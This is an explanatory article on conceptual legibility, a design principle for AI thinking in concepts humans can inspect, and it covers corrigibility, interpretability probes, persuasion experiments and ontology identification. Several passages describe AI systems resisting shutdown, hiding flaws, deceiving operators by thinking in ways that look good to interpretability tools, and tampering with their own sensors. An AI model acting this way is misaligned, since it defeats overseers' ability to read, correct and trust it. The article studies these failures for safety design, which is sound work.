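# Conceptual legibility: AI that reasons in concepts humans can inspect

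## The 2022 corrigibility list and the terms needed to read it

Conceptual legibility is a proposed design principle for artificial intelligence. It calls for a system to think in pieces that its human operators could describe briefly in their own concepts, so that they can look inside and read what it is doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, published the principle in a fantasy novel in 2022, as one entry in a list of safeguards. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued for two decades that advanced AI could escape human control.

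### The challenge

In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*, an essay listing his reasons for expecting advanced AI to end in catastrophe. In the top-rated comment, a reader claimed that many other people could have written such a list. Some readers then asked why he had never tested this. On June 19 he did, in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, a post on LessWrong, the discussion forum he founded. He thought little of such tests and expected this one to persuade nobody, but he gave readers about a day to write principles for a correctable AI before he released his own.

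The "tag" in the title is an instalment of a collaborative story in which co-authors take turns, each tagging the other to continue. Yudkowsky's instalment ran to 2,169 words. He wrote it in an afternoon and allowed an hour or two for polishing, which matters when a later argument depends on a single phrase in it. He also claimed to have invented every principle of this kind he knew of except "quantilization", Jessica Taylor's proposal that a system should pick at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one, and "myopia", which confines a system to short-term results. Readers answered with their own lists, while Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that a list was the right thing to write.

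Yudkowsky's list has sixteen headings. Most of them limit the size of the machine's task, how hard it searches for a solution, how far ahead it looks or what it may learn about. Others let people oversee the machine through off-switches, decisions reserved for its operators and internals that they can read. The list is advice to designers, and some of it would be dangerous as a goal for the machine itself, since a system told to reduce its impact as far as possible might try to freeze the whole universe in place.

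### The novel, dath ilan and the Thing

The novel is *Project Lawful*, also known as *Planecrash*. Yudkowsky wrote it under the pen-name Iarwain with a co-author who signs as lintamande, and it runs to roughly 1.8 million words of forum posts. The essay *Review: Planecrash* describes the set-up. Keltham, a young man from a world called dath ilan, dies in a plane crash and wakes up in a medieval country ruled by Hell, where he sets out to start a scientific revolution, largely by lecturing. His lectures cover real logic, probability and decision theory, and long stretches of the book have little to do with its plot.

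Yudkowsky introduced dath ilan before the novel, in an April Fool's Day post in which he claimed to be an average person from that world with no original ideas. The LessWrong wiki's entry on the setting, *dath ilan*, describes it as a parallel Earth of one billion people with a single government and an average IQ of 143 on our scale. Its technology is no better than ours, but its people are better at coordinating. When they see that they are heading for a bad outcome, they can agree to do something else and keep to the agreement. An order called the Keepers, who train in reasoning far more rigorously than anyone else, handles dangerous ideas. Dath ilan has also hidden its entire past from its population, including old books and cities.

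In the stories, AI seems to be a large part of the reason for the secrecy. In one scene from *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, a collection of passages from Yudkowsky's fiction, the highest Keeper tells the legislature that the universe has turned out more dangerous than anyone had hoped. She wants to slow or halt several technologies. She also wants about a fifth of the world's smart people to fake burnout or retirement and work on a secret project under maximum security. The project is based in the Basement of the World, which Ozy Brennan describes in the fan fiction *dark ilan* as a secret AI research laboratory.

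The researchers in the Basement have worked out the theory of a limited AI so that their civilization could build one quickly if an emergency left no better choice. They do not intend to build one as a precaution, because they consider it far too dangerous to keep around. The list calls this hypothetical machine "the Thing". It would carry out one bounded task and then be finished, and it would have to be safe despite the mistakes its builders would make by working in a hurry.

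The instalment is nonetheless a primary source, because it is where Yudkowsky set out the idea, and readers have treated it as one. He announced it to a forum of AI researchers as a list of principles for correctable AI, and noted that he had already written up some of the items, but not all, more seriously elsewhere. When Christopher King reposted the text on LessWrong in 2023 as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, he thought it came from a fictional role-playing server, but still recognised that it dealt directly with the alignment problem. A commenter had to tell him that Yudkowsky wrote it.

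One commenter on the wiki entry for *dath ilan* complained that mixing fiction with research makes it hard to tell what applies to the real world. Another replied that a logician wrote *Alice in Wonderland* without harming his logic. That reply is fair about authorship, but a participant in the discussion of *Review: Planecrash* pointed out that a novelist also decides what works in his world. Success there is therefore only weak evidence of success here. Dath ilan is an extreme case, since *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* reports that Yudkowsky has confirmed he thinks such a civilization would solve alignment in 97 percent of worlds. The list is good evidence of what he proposed but no evidence that anyone can build it.

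### Corrigibility and operators

A corrigible AI does not resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it, and ideally it supports them. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong gave the word this technical sense in the mid-2010s. Others have since used the word in other senses. Max Harms, for instance, wants an AI that defers to its human operators entirely and has no views of its own about how the world ought to be.

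Operators are the people who run the system and must be able to check and correct it. They may or may not be the programmers who built it.

Corrigibility needs a name because theorists do not expect AI systems to have it by default. The list borrows an example from the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, an animated broom whose goal is a full cauldron. The broom cannot fill the cauldron if someone switches it off or reprograms it to sweep. If it can foresee this, its goal gives it a reason to prevent both, and the same is true of nearly any other goal. This tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, is called instrumental convergence. Hiding a flaw from the operators can also serve the goal if they would otherwise repair the flaw.

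An operator who wants to correct a system therefore has to find out what is going on inside it, not just rely on its reports. For present-day AI, that means looking inside a neural network.

### What a neural network contains

Suppose a camera watches a workshop where a broom carries buckets of water to a cauldron. The camera sits below the cauldron's rim, so its pictures never show the water inside. Once a second it takes a coarse picture of 1,000 brightness values. A program receives the last sixty pictures, or 60,000 numbers, and returns one number, the probability that the cauldron will be full a minute from now.

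The program is a **neural network**, a chain of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. A layer computes each entry of the new list by multiplying every entry of the old list by its own weight, adding up the products and a constant, and applying a simple fixed function, for example one that replaces negative totals with zero. In symbols, h = f(Wx + b), where x is the old list, W the table of weights, b the constants, f the fixed function and h the new list. If the first layer produces 500 numbers, it alone has thirty million weights, and the network is still small by current standards.

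Engineers start those weights at random values and let a training procedure adjust them, rather than writing them by hand. They feed the network recordings whose outcome they already know and compute a penalty for each one. If p is the network's output, the penalty is −log p when the cauldron filled and −log(1 − p) when it did not. For a cauldron that filled, an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The training procedure, called gradient descent, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over many recordings.

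The penalty depends only on the output, and the procedure includes no description of water or buckets. The engineers choose the task, the recordings and the size of the layers, but they do not choose any concepts the network uses to get from pictures to predictions. As a result, Harms said in an interview with Robert Wiblin, with machine learning there is "very little ability to understand what is driving the machine at all".

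Something in those weights must nevertheless reflect how the workshop behaves, or the predictions would fail. The internal model that a system uses to predict its surroundings is its **world model**. A world model usually involves quantities that no sensor reports. Here the obvious one is the water level, which the camera cannot see but which explains a good deal of what it does see, such as the wet floor once the cauldron overflows. A quantity of this kind, which a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, is a **latent variable**. A statistician building the model by hand would write it in openly, and would get the probability of the pictures x by summing over the possible water levels z:

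P(x) = Σ P(z) · P(x given z)

For each possible water level, the formula multiplies how likely the pictures would be if that were the true level by how likely that level was to begin with. If a trained network tracks the water level at all, it does so somewhere among its thousands of unlabelled numbers, not in a line of code labelled z.

It also may not track the water level. Suppose the cauldron holds twenty buckets. One network might estimate how much water is in the cauldron, while another might count the broom's trips and raise its output as the count nears twenty. The two give the same predictions on every recording in which all the buckets arrive full and the cauldron doesn't leak, but their predictions differ once somebody drills a hole in it. These networks differ in their **ontology**, which in AI alignment means the set of basic concepts in which a mind or model represents the world.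 In philosophy, the word means the study of what exists. A person in the workshop thinks in terms of brooms, buckets, water and leaks, but many other sets of concepts would also work.

### Looking inside

As the network processes a recording, each layer produces a list of numbers called the layer's **activation**. Activations change with every new input, while the weights stay fixed after training, so researchers study activations to learn what a network represents at a given moment.

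They hope to find **features**, which are patterns or directions in the activations that each stand for one concept. A list of 500 numbers marks a point in a space of 500 dimensions, and a concept may correspond to movement along a slanted line through that space instead of to any single number. The table shows the idea with three numbers. Its last column is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, and the third has no effect.

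| Cauldron | Activation | Reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| empty | (3, 0, 5) | 1.8 |
| half full | (1, 4, 1) | 3.8 |
| full | (7, 2, 4) | 5.8 |

The reading along the slanted direction rises in equal steps as the cauldron fills. None of the three numbers rises steadily, so somebody who inspected them one at a time would miss the pattern.

A **linear probe**, the standard tool for finding such a direction, is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network. In the workshop, someone would dip a stick into the cauldron during a few thousand recordings and note whether the cauldron was full. The researchers would then fit weights w and a constant c so that the sign of w·h + c, where h is the activation, matches the notes. In the toy table, the direction above with a cut-off at 4.8 does this perfectly. The probe must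 then also work on recordings not used to fit it.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information in an easily readable form. It doesn't show whether later layers use that information, or which concept the probe has found. A probe for "full" would work just as well on the network that only counts trips, until the leak. Probing also requires someone to have the concept beforehand, because the notes the probe has to match come from a person with a dipstick.

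**Interpretability** is both a property of AI systems and the research field that pursues it. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, a 2023 post that expands one reader's answer to Yudkowsky's challenge, defines the property as people's ability to follow the system's internal logic, how it reached its decisions, what it currently plans and what it expects to result from the plan. The field includes probing and many other methods. As a promising example, the post cites OpenAI's use of one language model, GPT-4, to explain individual units of an older one, GPT-2. Most of this work tries to make sense of what a network has learned after training is finished. It can succeed even when every feature of the network takes a page of mathematics to describe. Such a network would still not be conceptually legible, because conceptual legibility requires parts that can be described by a short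 phrase in the operators' own terms.

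## What conceptual legibility asks, and why explanations are not enough

Yudkowsky stated the principle twice, first in an explanatory paragraph and then in a one-line summary at the end of the list. The two versions differ slightly in what they require, and neither defines how short a "short description" has to be.

### The two wordings

*Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reprints a summary of conceptual legibility that requires an AI, "as much as possible", to do "its own thinking" in a language built from "conceptual pieces" that the people who run it could describe briefly in their own "mental language".

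"Its own thinking" means the computation that decides what the system does. If that computation is unreadable, the system isn't conceptually legible, even if it also produces an accurate, readable report. The "conceptual pieces" are the basic concepts the computation uses. In the workshop, they might include the water level, a bucket and a leak, but not a whole plan for filling the cauldron. "Mental language" refers to the concepts the operators have, not the words they use for them, so the same system can be legible to one team and not to another. For example, a system that reasons about covalent bonds can be legible to chemists but not to most other people. Designers therefore have to decide who the operators will be before they can tell whether the system is legible.

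The phrase "as much as possible" makes legibility a matter of degree. A system with a few opaque parts is more legible than one with many, and the wording leaves designers to judge where opacity would do the least harm.

The longer version goes further and calls for "reasonably (not maximally) short descriptions" of solutions "at all levels of cognitive subtask". A subtask is any smaller problem the system has to solve as part of its main one, such as finding a route around a table. If the solution has a short description in "a conceptual language not too far from the language of the operators", the operators can inspect the system's internals and work out what it is doing at that point.

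The summary therefore covers the system's vocabulary, and the longer version also covers what the system builds from it. Another item on the list depends on the stricter reading, because Yudkowsky wants operators to take over vital mental steps where they can, and he notes that they can do this only if the steps are legible enough.

He had earlier proposed a broader idea, the effability principle. According to *Understandability principle*, a page on Arbital, a site that explains alignment, people are safer "the more you understand the inner structure of how your AI thinks". A team could satisfy this by learning the mathematics the AI thinks in, however strange, whereas conceptual legibility requires designing the AI to reason in concepts humans can inspect.

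Under a competing view, the supervisability principle, designers should match a system's behaviour to human behaviour as closely as they can, because human behaviour is the only thing they can point to as already aligned. They should worry less about smaller parts that they cannot compare with anything. In the workshop, however, a network that counts the broom's trips and one that tracks the water behave identically until the cauldron leaks, so an operator who wants to know before a leak which network he has must look inside it.

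### A measure of "short"

Yudkowsky did not specify a unit of length for his list, and neither did the readers who answered his challenge. One candidate is the bit, which in information theory is one yes-or-no choice. This goes beyond his text, and he may have had nothing so definite in mind. On this reading, the length of a concept c is the number of bits in its shortest definition in the operators' language.

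If the operators share 4,096 everyday concepts, twelve yes-or-no choices can pick out any one of them, because 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12. Each concept therefore takes 12 bits to specify. A concept they lack but can define takes 12 bits for each everyday concept in its definition, if we ignore grammar. For example, "a bucket whose water leaks out before the broom carrying it reaches the cauldron" uses eight everyday concepts (bucket, water, leak, before, broom, carry, reach, cauldron), so it takes 96 bits.

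A neural network might easily compute a weighted sum over 500 variables. Even if every variable had an everyday name, each term would need 12 bits for the name and, if a weight can take 256 different values, 8 bits for the weight. Describing the sum would then take 500 × 20 = 10,000 bits, about a hundred times as many as the leaky bucket, although each term is easy to understand.

| Concept | Definition in the operators' language | Cost in bits |
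|---|---|---|
| full | one everyday concept | 12 |
| a bucket that leaks on the way | eight everyday concepts | 8 × 12 = 96 |
| the ten largest terms of the sum | ten named variables with weights | 10 × 20 = 200 |
| the whole sum | 500 named variables with weights | 500 × 20 = 10,000 |

The 200-bit entry is an approximation. If ten variables carry most of the weight, operators can rely on those ten most of the time, but they miss whatever the other 490 terms contribute. Anyone who offers a short description of a machine's concept also has to say how much of the machine's behaviour it accounts for.

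The measure also explains the parenthesis "(not maximally)". "Flood the workshop" takes two everyday concepts, or 24 bits, and it does fill the cauldron. "Carry twenty buckets of water to the cauldron, then stop" takes seven, or 84 bits. A system that always preferred the shortest description would choose the flood, because every limit and exception in a careful plan adds bits. A ceiling of, say, 200 bits would allow both plans and leave the choice to other considerations. Yudkowsky similarly wants the system to pick an unsurprising solution but not the least surprising one, since anything at an extreme is likely to be odd in other ways too.

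Operators can also learn the 10,000-bit sum once and name it, after which they can refer to it in little more than 12 bits. The question is then how much they would have to learn in total, and a standard theorem shows where the effort is needed.

Mathematicians call the length of an object's shortest description its Kolmogorov complexity. A description here is a program that prints the object, and K_A(x) is the length of the shortest such program for x in the language A. The invariance theorem says that for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every x,

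K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

To prove this, we put an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of the shortest description of x in B. The result is a description of x in A. The interpreter acts as a dictionary that translates B into A, and its length is c, which does not depend on x.

The fixed constant is negligible next to a large enough object, and mathematicians study objects of unlimited size. But it can be enormous next to a concept of 12 or 96 bits. Suppose A is the operators' language, B is the machine's, and the machine has 4,096 concepts of its own. If each is a familiar human concept under another label, the dictionary needs 4,096 × 12 bits, or about 49,000. If each needs a 10,000-bit definition, the dictionary needs about 41 million bits. The theorem holds in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which is real. All the difficulty of conceptual legibility comes from that dictionary,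 and its length depends on whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, which researchers still dispute.

The theorem applies to human concepts only by analogy, because they do not form a programming language. No algorithm can find the shortest description of every object, and this further fact about Kolmogorov complexity does seem to matter in practice. An operator who has a short definition of a concept knows that the concept is simple, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the concept is complex, because a shorter definition may exist.

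### Pieces, plans and actions

A plan can be too long to keep in mind even when every step is legible. Suppose a plan has 10,000 steps and each step takes 96 bits. The whole plan takes 960,000 bits, and no operator will keep all of that in mind. Large computer programs already have this problem, since a programmer may understand every instruction in one and still have no idea why it crashes.

The longer wording helps here because it applies to subtasks at every level. Suppose the system groups its steps in tens, groups those groups in tens, and so on up to the whole plan. If each entry takes 96 bits, the ten-entry list at the top of the plan takes 960. An operator who wonders about one step can reach it by reading four such lists, which total 3,840 bits. He can check any branch this way, though he still can't read the whole plan.

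This arrangement reveals what the system is trying to do more reliably than what will happen. Suppose a thousand of the steps each leave a scrap of wood in the shed, enough for a second broom. If the system is building a second broom on purpose, that broom is the solution to some subtask, and under the longer wording it must have a short description. If the wood merely piles up, no subtask mentions it, and a person could understand every list without learning about the pile. Yudkowsky's list deals with such side effects separately, through components that check finished plans for long-range effects and play no part in the planning.

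An alarming action can have a short description. "Destroy the workshop by fire" takes 36 bits. Keeping a broom upright while it carries a full bucket is harmless, but a description of how the broom does it might involve hundreds of small corrections a second. Yudkowsky addresses the action itself under "conservatism", which calls for an ordinary solution, such as an ordinary banana, wherever one will do. He introduces legibility right afterwards as a further ideal. Conservatism measures how surprising a solution is by the system's own probabilities, while legibility measures how long the solution takes to describe in the operators' concepts. A solution could be routine by the probabilities of a machine with an alien ontology and still take 10,000 bits to describe in its operators' concepts.

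### Reading a thought and receiving an explanation

Yudkowsky calls it "obviously dangerous" to let a system reason in any way and have it explain itself in plain language, which might seem an easy alternative if the pieces require too many resources. He gives the reason in one sentence, which describes a machine that sends its operators a string of words in order to put their brains into a state defined as "understanding". The argument can be spelled out in six steps.

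1. The operators have to judge a plan before the system carries it out.
2. The plan has no short description in their concepts, so they cannot read it for themselves.
3. They depend on a message about the plan, and the system has to choose that message from a huge number of possible ones.
4. It chooses the message for its effect on the operators, namely that they end up in the state the designers have defined as understanding.
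5. Some messages produce that state although they are false, or because they omit the one fact that would have changed the operators' minds.
6. The operators cannot expose such a message by comparing it with the plan, because they cannot read the plan.

So the state is weak evidence about the plan, and it gets weaker as the system gets better at producing the state. An internal state that the operators decode for themselves is stronger evidence, because it exists to help fill the cauldron and nobody selected it for its effect on a reader. Historians trust a merchant's private ledger over his letters to the tax collector for a similar reason.

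The claim that the system chooses its message for the effect is the easiest to dispute, because good teachers also choose their words for the effect on their pupils, and we don't usually consider that dangerous. But pupils can test what they learn on exercises and find out if it was wrong. Designers could imitate this by rewarding accurate explanations of plans that people can check, in the hope that the system stays accurate about plans they can't. Whether that hope is reasonable is the central question of research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report honestly what it knows.

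Even if a plan is unreadable as a whole, some questions about it, such as "Will anyone be hurt?", may have short answers. A yes or no is a single bit, while a 300-word message, at 12 bits a word, is one of 2 to the power of 3,600 possible messages. Having so many options makes it much easier to find a message that sways a particular reader. The components that check Yudkowsky's plans for side effects return only a yes or a no, which can still be false but gives little opportunity to sway the reader.

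The last doubt is that a system's internal states remain good evidence only as long as nobody selects them for how they look. Designers who retrain the system whenever those states alarm them are selecting them in this way, and the states may then change much as a merchant's ledger does once he learns that the tax collector reads it.

### What experiments on persuasion add

Much of this argument rests on the claim that people can feel they understand something and still be wrong about it. Experiments on political persuasion offer some evidence for this. They used language models to write text meant to influence readers, but they did not test explanations of an AI's plans.

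Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. In some conditions the model drafted at least twelve replies at every turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion, then picked the draft with the largest predicted shift. This is close to the procedure Yudkowsky warns about, on a small scale. Selecting replies this way increased the average shift by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale with two open models, which also made about one more checkable claim per conversation. With commercial models the increase was only about 0.6 points.

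The second model was built only to predict changes of opinion, not to favour falsehoods. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues report that where their training and prompting methods made the models more persuasive, they also systematically made them less accurate. We would expect this from the argument when a system selects messages for their effect and nothing in the selection rewards truth.

In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models could be more persuasive than skilled people. The four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy, chatted about it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. Elite competitive debaters shifted opinion by 8.3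 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems lost their lead over debaters who had returned for extra coaching. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points.

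The findings about truth are more worrying for an operator who relies on explanations. The researchers checked every claim with an automated fact-checker. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Designers who defined "understanding" by what people say about their own understanding would roughly be measuring that feeling, which in these conversations did not depend on whether the claims were true.

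The situation in these experiments is quite different from that of an engineer reviewing a plan. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger about politics, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade. Operators would be specialists with more time and a professional duty to be suspicious, and they could run tests and question the system again the next day. A system trained to explain itself accurately might also behave quite differently from one instructed to persuade.

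The statistics have limits too. Across thirteen experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasiveness, and the average number of accurate claims for 75 percent. But the researchers varied how much the AI systems could write, not how much of it was true, and they say they cannot tell from their data why making more claims is more persuasive. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a system can be persuasive without making much up. And it isn't always bad for people to change their minds after hearing a lot of facts, provided the facts are right.

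Five to ten months later, a survey found that the shift produced by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decay would matter a great deal in an election campaign, but it does little to protect operators who approve a plan once and see it carried out the same afternoon. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that misaligned systems could sway their auditors, though they did not test it. Their results make it hard to defend the idea that people will notice when a fluent explanation is false. It is still unknown how often skilled operators would be fooled.

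### Other answers to the challenge

Several people who took up Yudkowsky's challenge also wanted readable thoughts, but they put the readability in different places.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made understandability one of his main headings. He wanted a system with "a human-legible ontology" whose reasoning makes sense to a person. He also added a condition that Yudkowsky's wording lacks: designers should be able to rule out every "side channel", meaning any influence on the system's behaviour that runs through processing people cannot read. Without this condition, most of a system's computation could be legible while its important decisions were made in the part that is not. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks can meet the condition.

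Wentworth warns that such principles are advice to designers, not goals for the machine, and legibility is a good example. A system that aimed to have thoughts its operators find easy to describe could do so by changing the operators. It could teach them new words that fit its thoughts badly but leave the operators satisfied, which would bring back the danger of explanations chosen for their effect.

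The same distinction helps with an objection from Max Harms. He liked the principle enough to add it to his own list, but he saw a conflict with another of Yudkowsky's items, which forbids the Thing to model other minds in accurate detail. A machine that thinks in its operators' concepts seems to need a model of how they think. It may not need one if the designers know those concepts and build them in beforehand. Wentworth even thought that the two principles complement each other. A system that isn't supposed to model people cannot check whether its plans are what people want, so people have to check the plans themselves, which requires plans they can read.

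He admitted that a system that followed all his principles would probably do nothing useful at first except stop and report errors, but he thought this acceptable because people would learn something from the errors. He also worried that if designers kept changing a system until the visible failures stopped, it might still fail in ways they couldn't see.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, produced fifteen items in about forty minutes, two of them about interpretability. One was to give the system strong incentives to divide itself into modules that exchange readable messages. This is easier to satisfy than Yudkowsky's demand, because the inside of each module can stay opaque as long as people can understand the messages. It is also weaker, because two modules that learn together might come to use "bucket" for something that has no everyday name, and an operator could not tell this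 from reading the message. To rule this out, the operator would have to look inside the modules, or at least test whether they respond to the word as they should.

Kulveit also suggested an independent "translator" that produces explanations at a human level. A separate translator gains nothing when the operators approve the plan, but the problem of selection remains. If people train it by rewarding explanations that satisfy them, it will learn to satisfy them, even if it has no stake in the plan. Wentworth disagreed with the whole approach. He considered a ban on handing interpretation over to another AI system so obvious that he had left it off his list. Their disagreement is about whether anyone can check a translator on the plans for which people need it most. Yudkowsky's principle is meant to make a translator unnecessary.

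Christiano objected that lists approach the question at the wrong level of abstraction, because he couldn't see what a designer would do with a long series of desirable behaviours such as "shuts down when asked". He preferred to think about how people produce a system or how it operates, and why that would make it correctable. His objection fits some of Yudkowsky's items better than others. Conceptual legibility does describe how a system operates, but the list offers no method for producing such a system, and Christiano was right about that.

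Christiano's own account of corrigibility begins with how people evaluate a system. An AI can earn a good rating by doing what its operators want and keeping them informed, or by deceiving them so thoroughly that they never notice. Half-hearted deception earns the worst ratings because the operators catch it. In one of his examples, operators inspect an AI's thinking with interpretability tools. The AI might ignore the tools, notice them and deliberately think in ways that look good, or also try to hide the evidence that it is doing so and fail. Each of these behaviours would look worse to the operators than the one before. But if the AI hid the evidence successfully, they would see nothing wrong and give it the highest rating.

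The example shows that operators can't simply trust what they read of an AI's thoughts, because the AI may try to deceive them there too. But to hide evidence successfully, the AI needs to do some of its thinking where they can't read it. If all of its thinking used concepts the operators could read, they could also read its intention to look good. Conceptual legibility would therefore have to cover all of the AI's thinking, which makes Wentworth's ban on side channels an important part of the requirement. If only most of the thinking were legible, deception would probably develop in the rest, particularly if designers punished every bad thought they found in the readable part.

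One reply to Christiano tried to reconcile the two approaches by treating the principles as design features that make thorough deception harder to achieve. For instance, an elaborate cover-up usually requires large changes to the world, which a system built for low impact would avoid, though not always. Legible thinking would be another such obstacle to deception.

Christiano still thought it better in most cases to work directly on eliciting latent knowledge. He expected the core difficulties to be much the same, and it is clearer what a solution to that problem would have to do. He saw an honest account of what is going on as close to the essence of corrigibility, and lying about tampered sensors as the central failure of corrigibility. His approach still relies on the report that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid, but aims to make it honest. It would also apply to systems that nobody designed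 to be legible, including nearly all existing large networks.

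## Ontology identification, or finding a human concept in a changing world model

Ontology identification is the problem of finding which part of a machine's world model corresponds to a human concept such as "water", and of finding it again after learning changes the model. Somebody has to solve it whether operators read the machine's thoughts directly or rely on an honest report. Researchers first studied it as a problem about goals, because a designer who wants a cauldron full of water has to connect that goal to whatever the machine uses to represent water.

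### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky's standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define, so the vagueness of human values can't explain any failure that remains. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts a carbon atom as diamond while it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The machine's score is the time each atom spends bonded this way, added up over all atoms and the whole history of the universe. The machine also has practically unlimited computing power, so slow computation can't explain a failure either.

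The definition is about the world, but the machine chooses its actions using its world model, and the programmers have to write the goal before they know what that model will look like. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. The programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, since physicists may yet find something beneath quarks. Or they may know exactly what diamond is but not know how the machine represents it.

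The technical tutorial *ontology identification* describes a programmer who shows an AI graphite and diamond through its webcam and notes which parts of its model respond. This works, much as a linear probe does, until the AI reorganises its model to save computation and the notes no longer apply. According to Arbital, such a reorganisation is likely to happen long before a machine discovers any new physics. The new-physics example is easier to follow step by step, though, and raises most of the same issues.

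### From atoms to protons

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about what is inside them. They build an AI whose world model stores each atom as an object with a type number and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon has type 6, so the goal is easy to write:

U = the number of type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four objects, all of type 6

Then the AI learns from experiments that atoms have parts. Its best model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and what used to be a type-6 object is a cluster with six protons in the middle. Nothing in the model has type 6 any more, so U is 0 whether a warehouse is full of diamonds or empty. A person would decide that carbon atoms had been six-proton clusters all along, but the formula contains no instruction to do that.

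The designers could keep the old concept by allowing only world models built from classical atoms, which always give U something to count. The AI must then explain nuclear experiments with classical atoms alone. According to Arbital, the simplest such explanation is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the AI's webcam. On this hypothesis our diamonds are part of the simulation and do not count, so the AI tries to make diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation, though it isn't clear what it would actually do.

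Letting the AI use better models does not help if U stays the same. Suppose the AI gives the nuclear model a probability of 99.9 percent and the giant computer 0.1 percent. Plan A fills a warehouse in our world with diamond. Plan B makes nothing here but would add ten correctly bonded carbon atoms to the outer universe, if there is one.

Plan A: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0 = 0

Plan B: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.01

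The AI chooses plan B even though it is almost certain that the outer universe does not exist. If its goal gives every outcome in a model the same score, the AI chooses exactly as it would if it firmly believed the model was false.

Another fix defines the goal by sensor readings. The AI's webcam delivers the same kind of data whatever the AI believes about physics, so a goal such as "receive pictures of diamonds" still applies when the AI's model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power described by Marcus Hutter, avoids the problem by maximizing a reward signal that it receives as an input. But an AI with the diamond-picture goal can take control of its webcam and show itself photographs. A more careful version would aim at whatever causes the pictures. But every picture has many causes, including the lamp and the lens, and designers can pick out the right one only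 if they can already interpret the model.

### Matching two models by their predictions

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the most explicit early attempt to translate an agent's goal from one ontology to another. De Blanc argued that designers will want agents that can replace their ontologies, because an agent that never can will not be very powerful. But a goal that refers to states of the old ontology may have no definite meaning in the new one, and the agent cannot make plans until it has translated the goal. He called this an ontological crisis. He rejected goals about sensor readings because builders care about changes in the world, and any signal is only a proxy for those changes.

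His method translates each state of the new model back into the old model and lets the old goal score the translation:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t given s) · U_old(t)

Here φ(t given s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t, and the sum runs over all old states. De Blanc chose φ, together with a companion map from old states to new ones, to minimize the total discrepancy between the two models' predictions. The method translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's direct prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and for the sensor readings too.

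De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of a simple search program, with values rounded. The last column applies the same map to a goal he did not consider, standing on the second square from the left.

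| New square | Corresponding old square | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end keeps its value, as most people would expect. The result for the other goal is worse, because the middle square is now worth half as much as success, even though standing there does not achieve any part of the goal. Arbital advises against letting an AI optimise a mixture of possible meanings like this, and recommends having it ask the programmers which one they meant.

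De Blanc called his method ad hoc and warned that it becomes unworkable for large models. It also assumes that the sensors and possible actions stay the same. The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. A thesis from the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that ontology identification covers many problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods. One large group involves changes in how finely a model divides the world. Success in the corridor may therefore tell us little about how well a method would identify a concept like diamond, and even less about a concept like happiness.

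### Candidates that agree until the AI acts

We cannot use predictions to choose between two translations that predict the same things. Suppose every diamond in the programmers' records consisted of carbon-12, which has six neutrons, and nobody had ever tampered with the instruments. At least three meanings of "carbon" would then fit all the data.

| Meaning of "carbon" | Carbon-12 | Carbon-14 | Faked instrument reading |
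|---|---|---|---|
| six protons, any number of neutrons | yes | yes | no |
| six protons and six neutrons | yes | no | no |
| whatever makes the instruments report carbon | yes | yes | yes |

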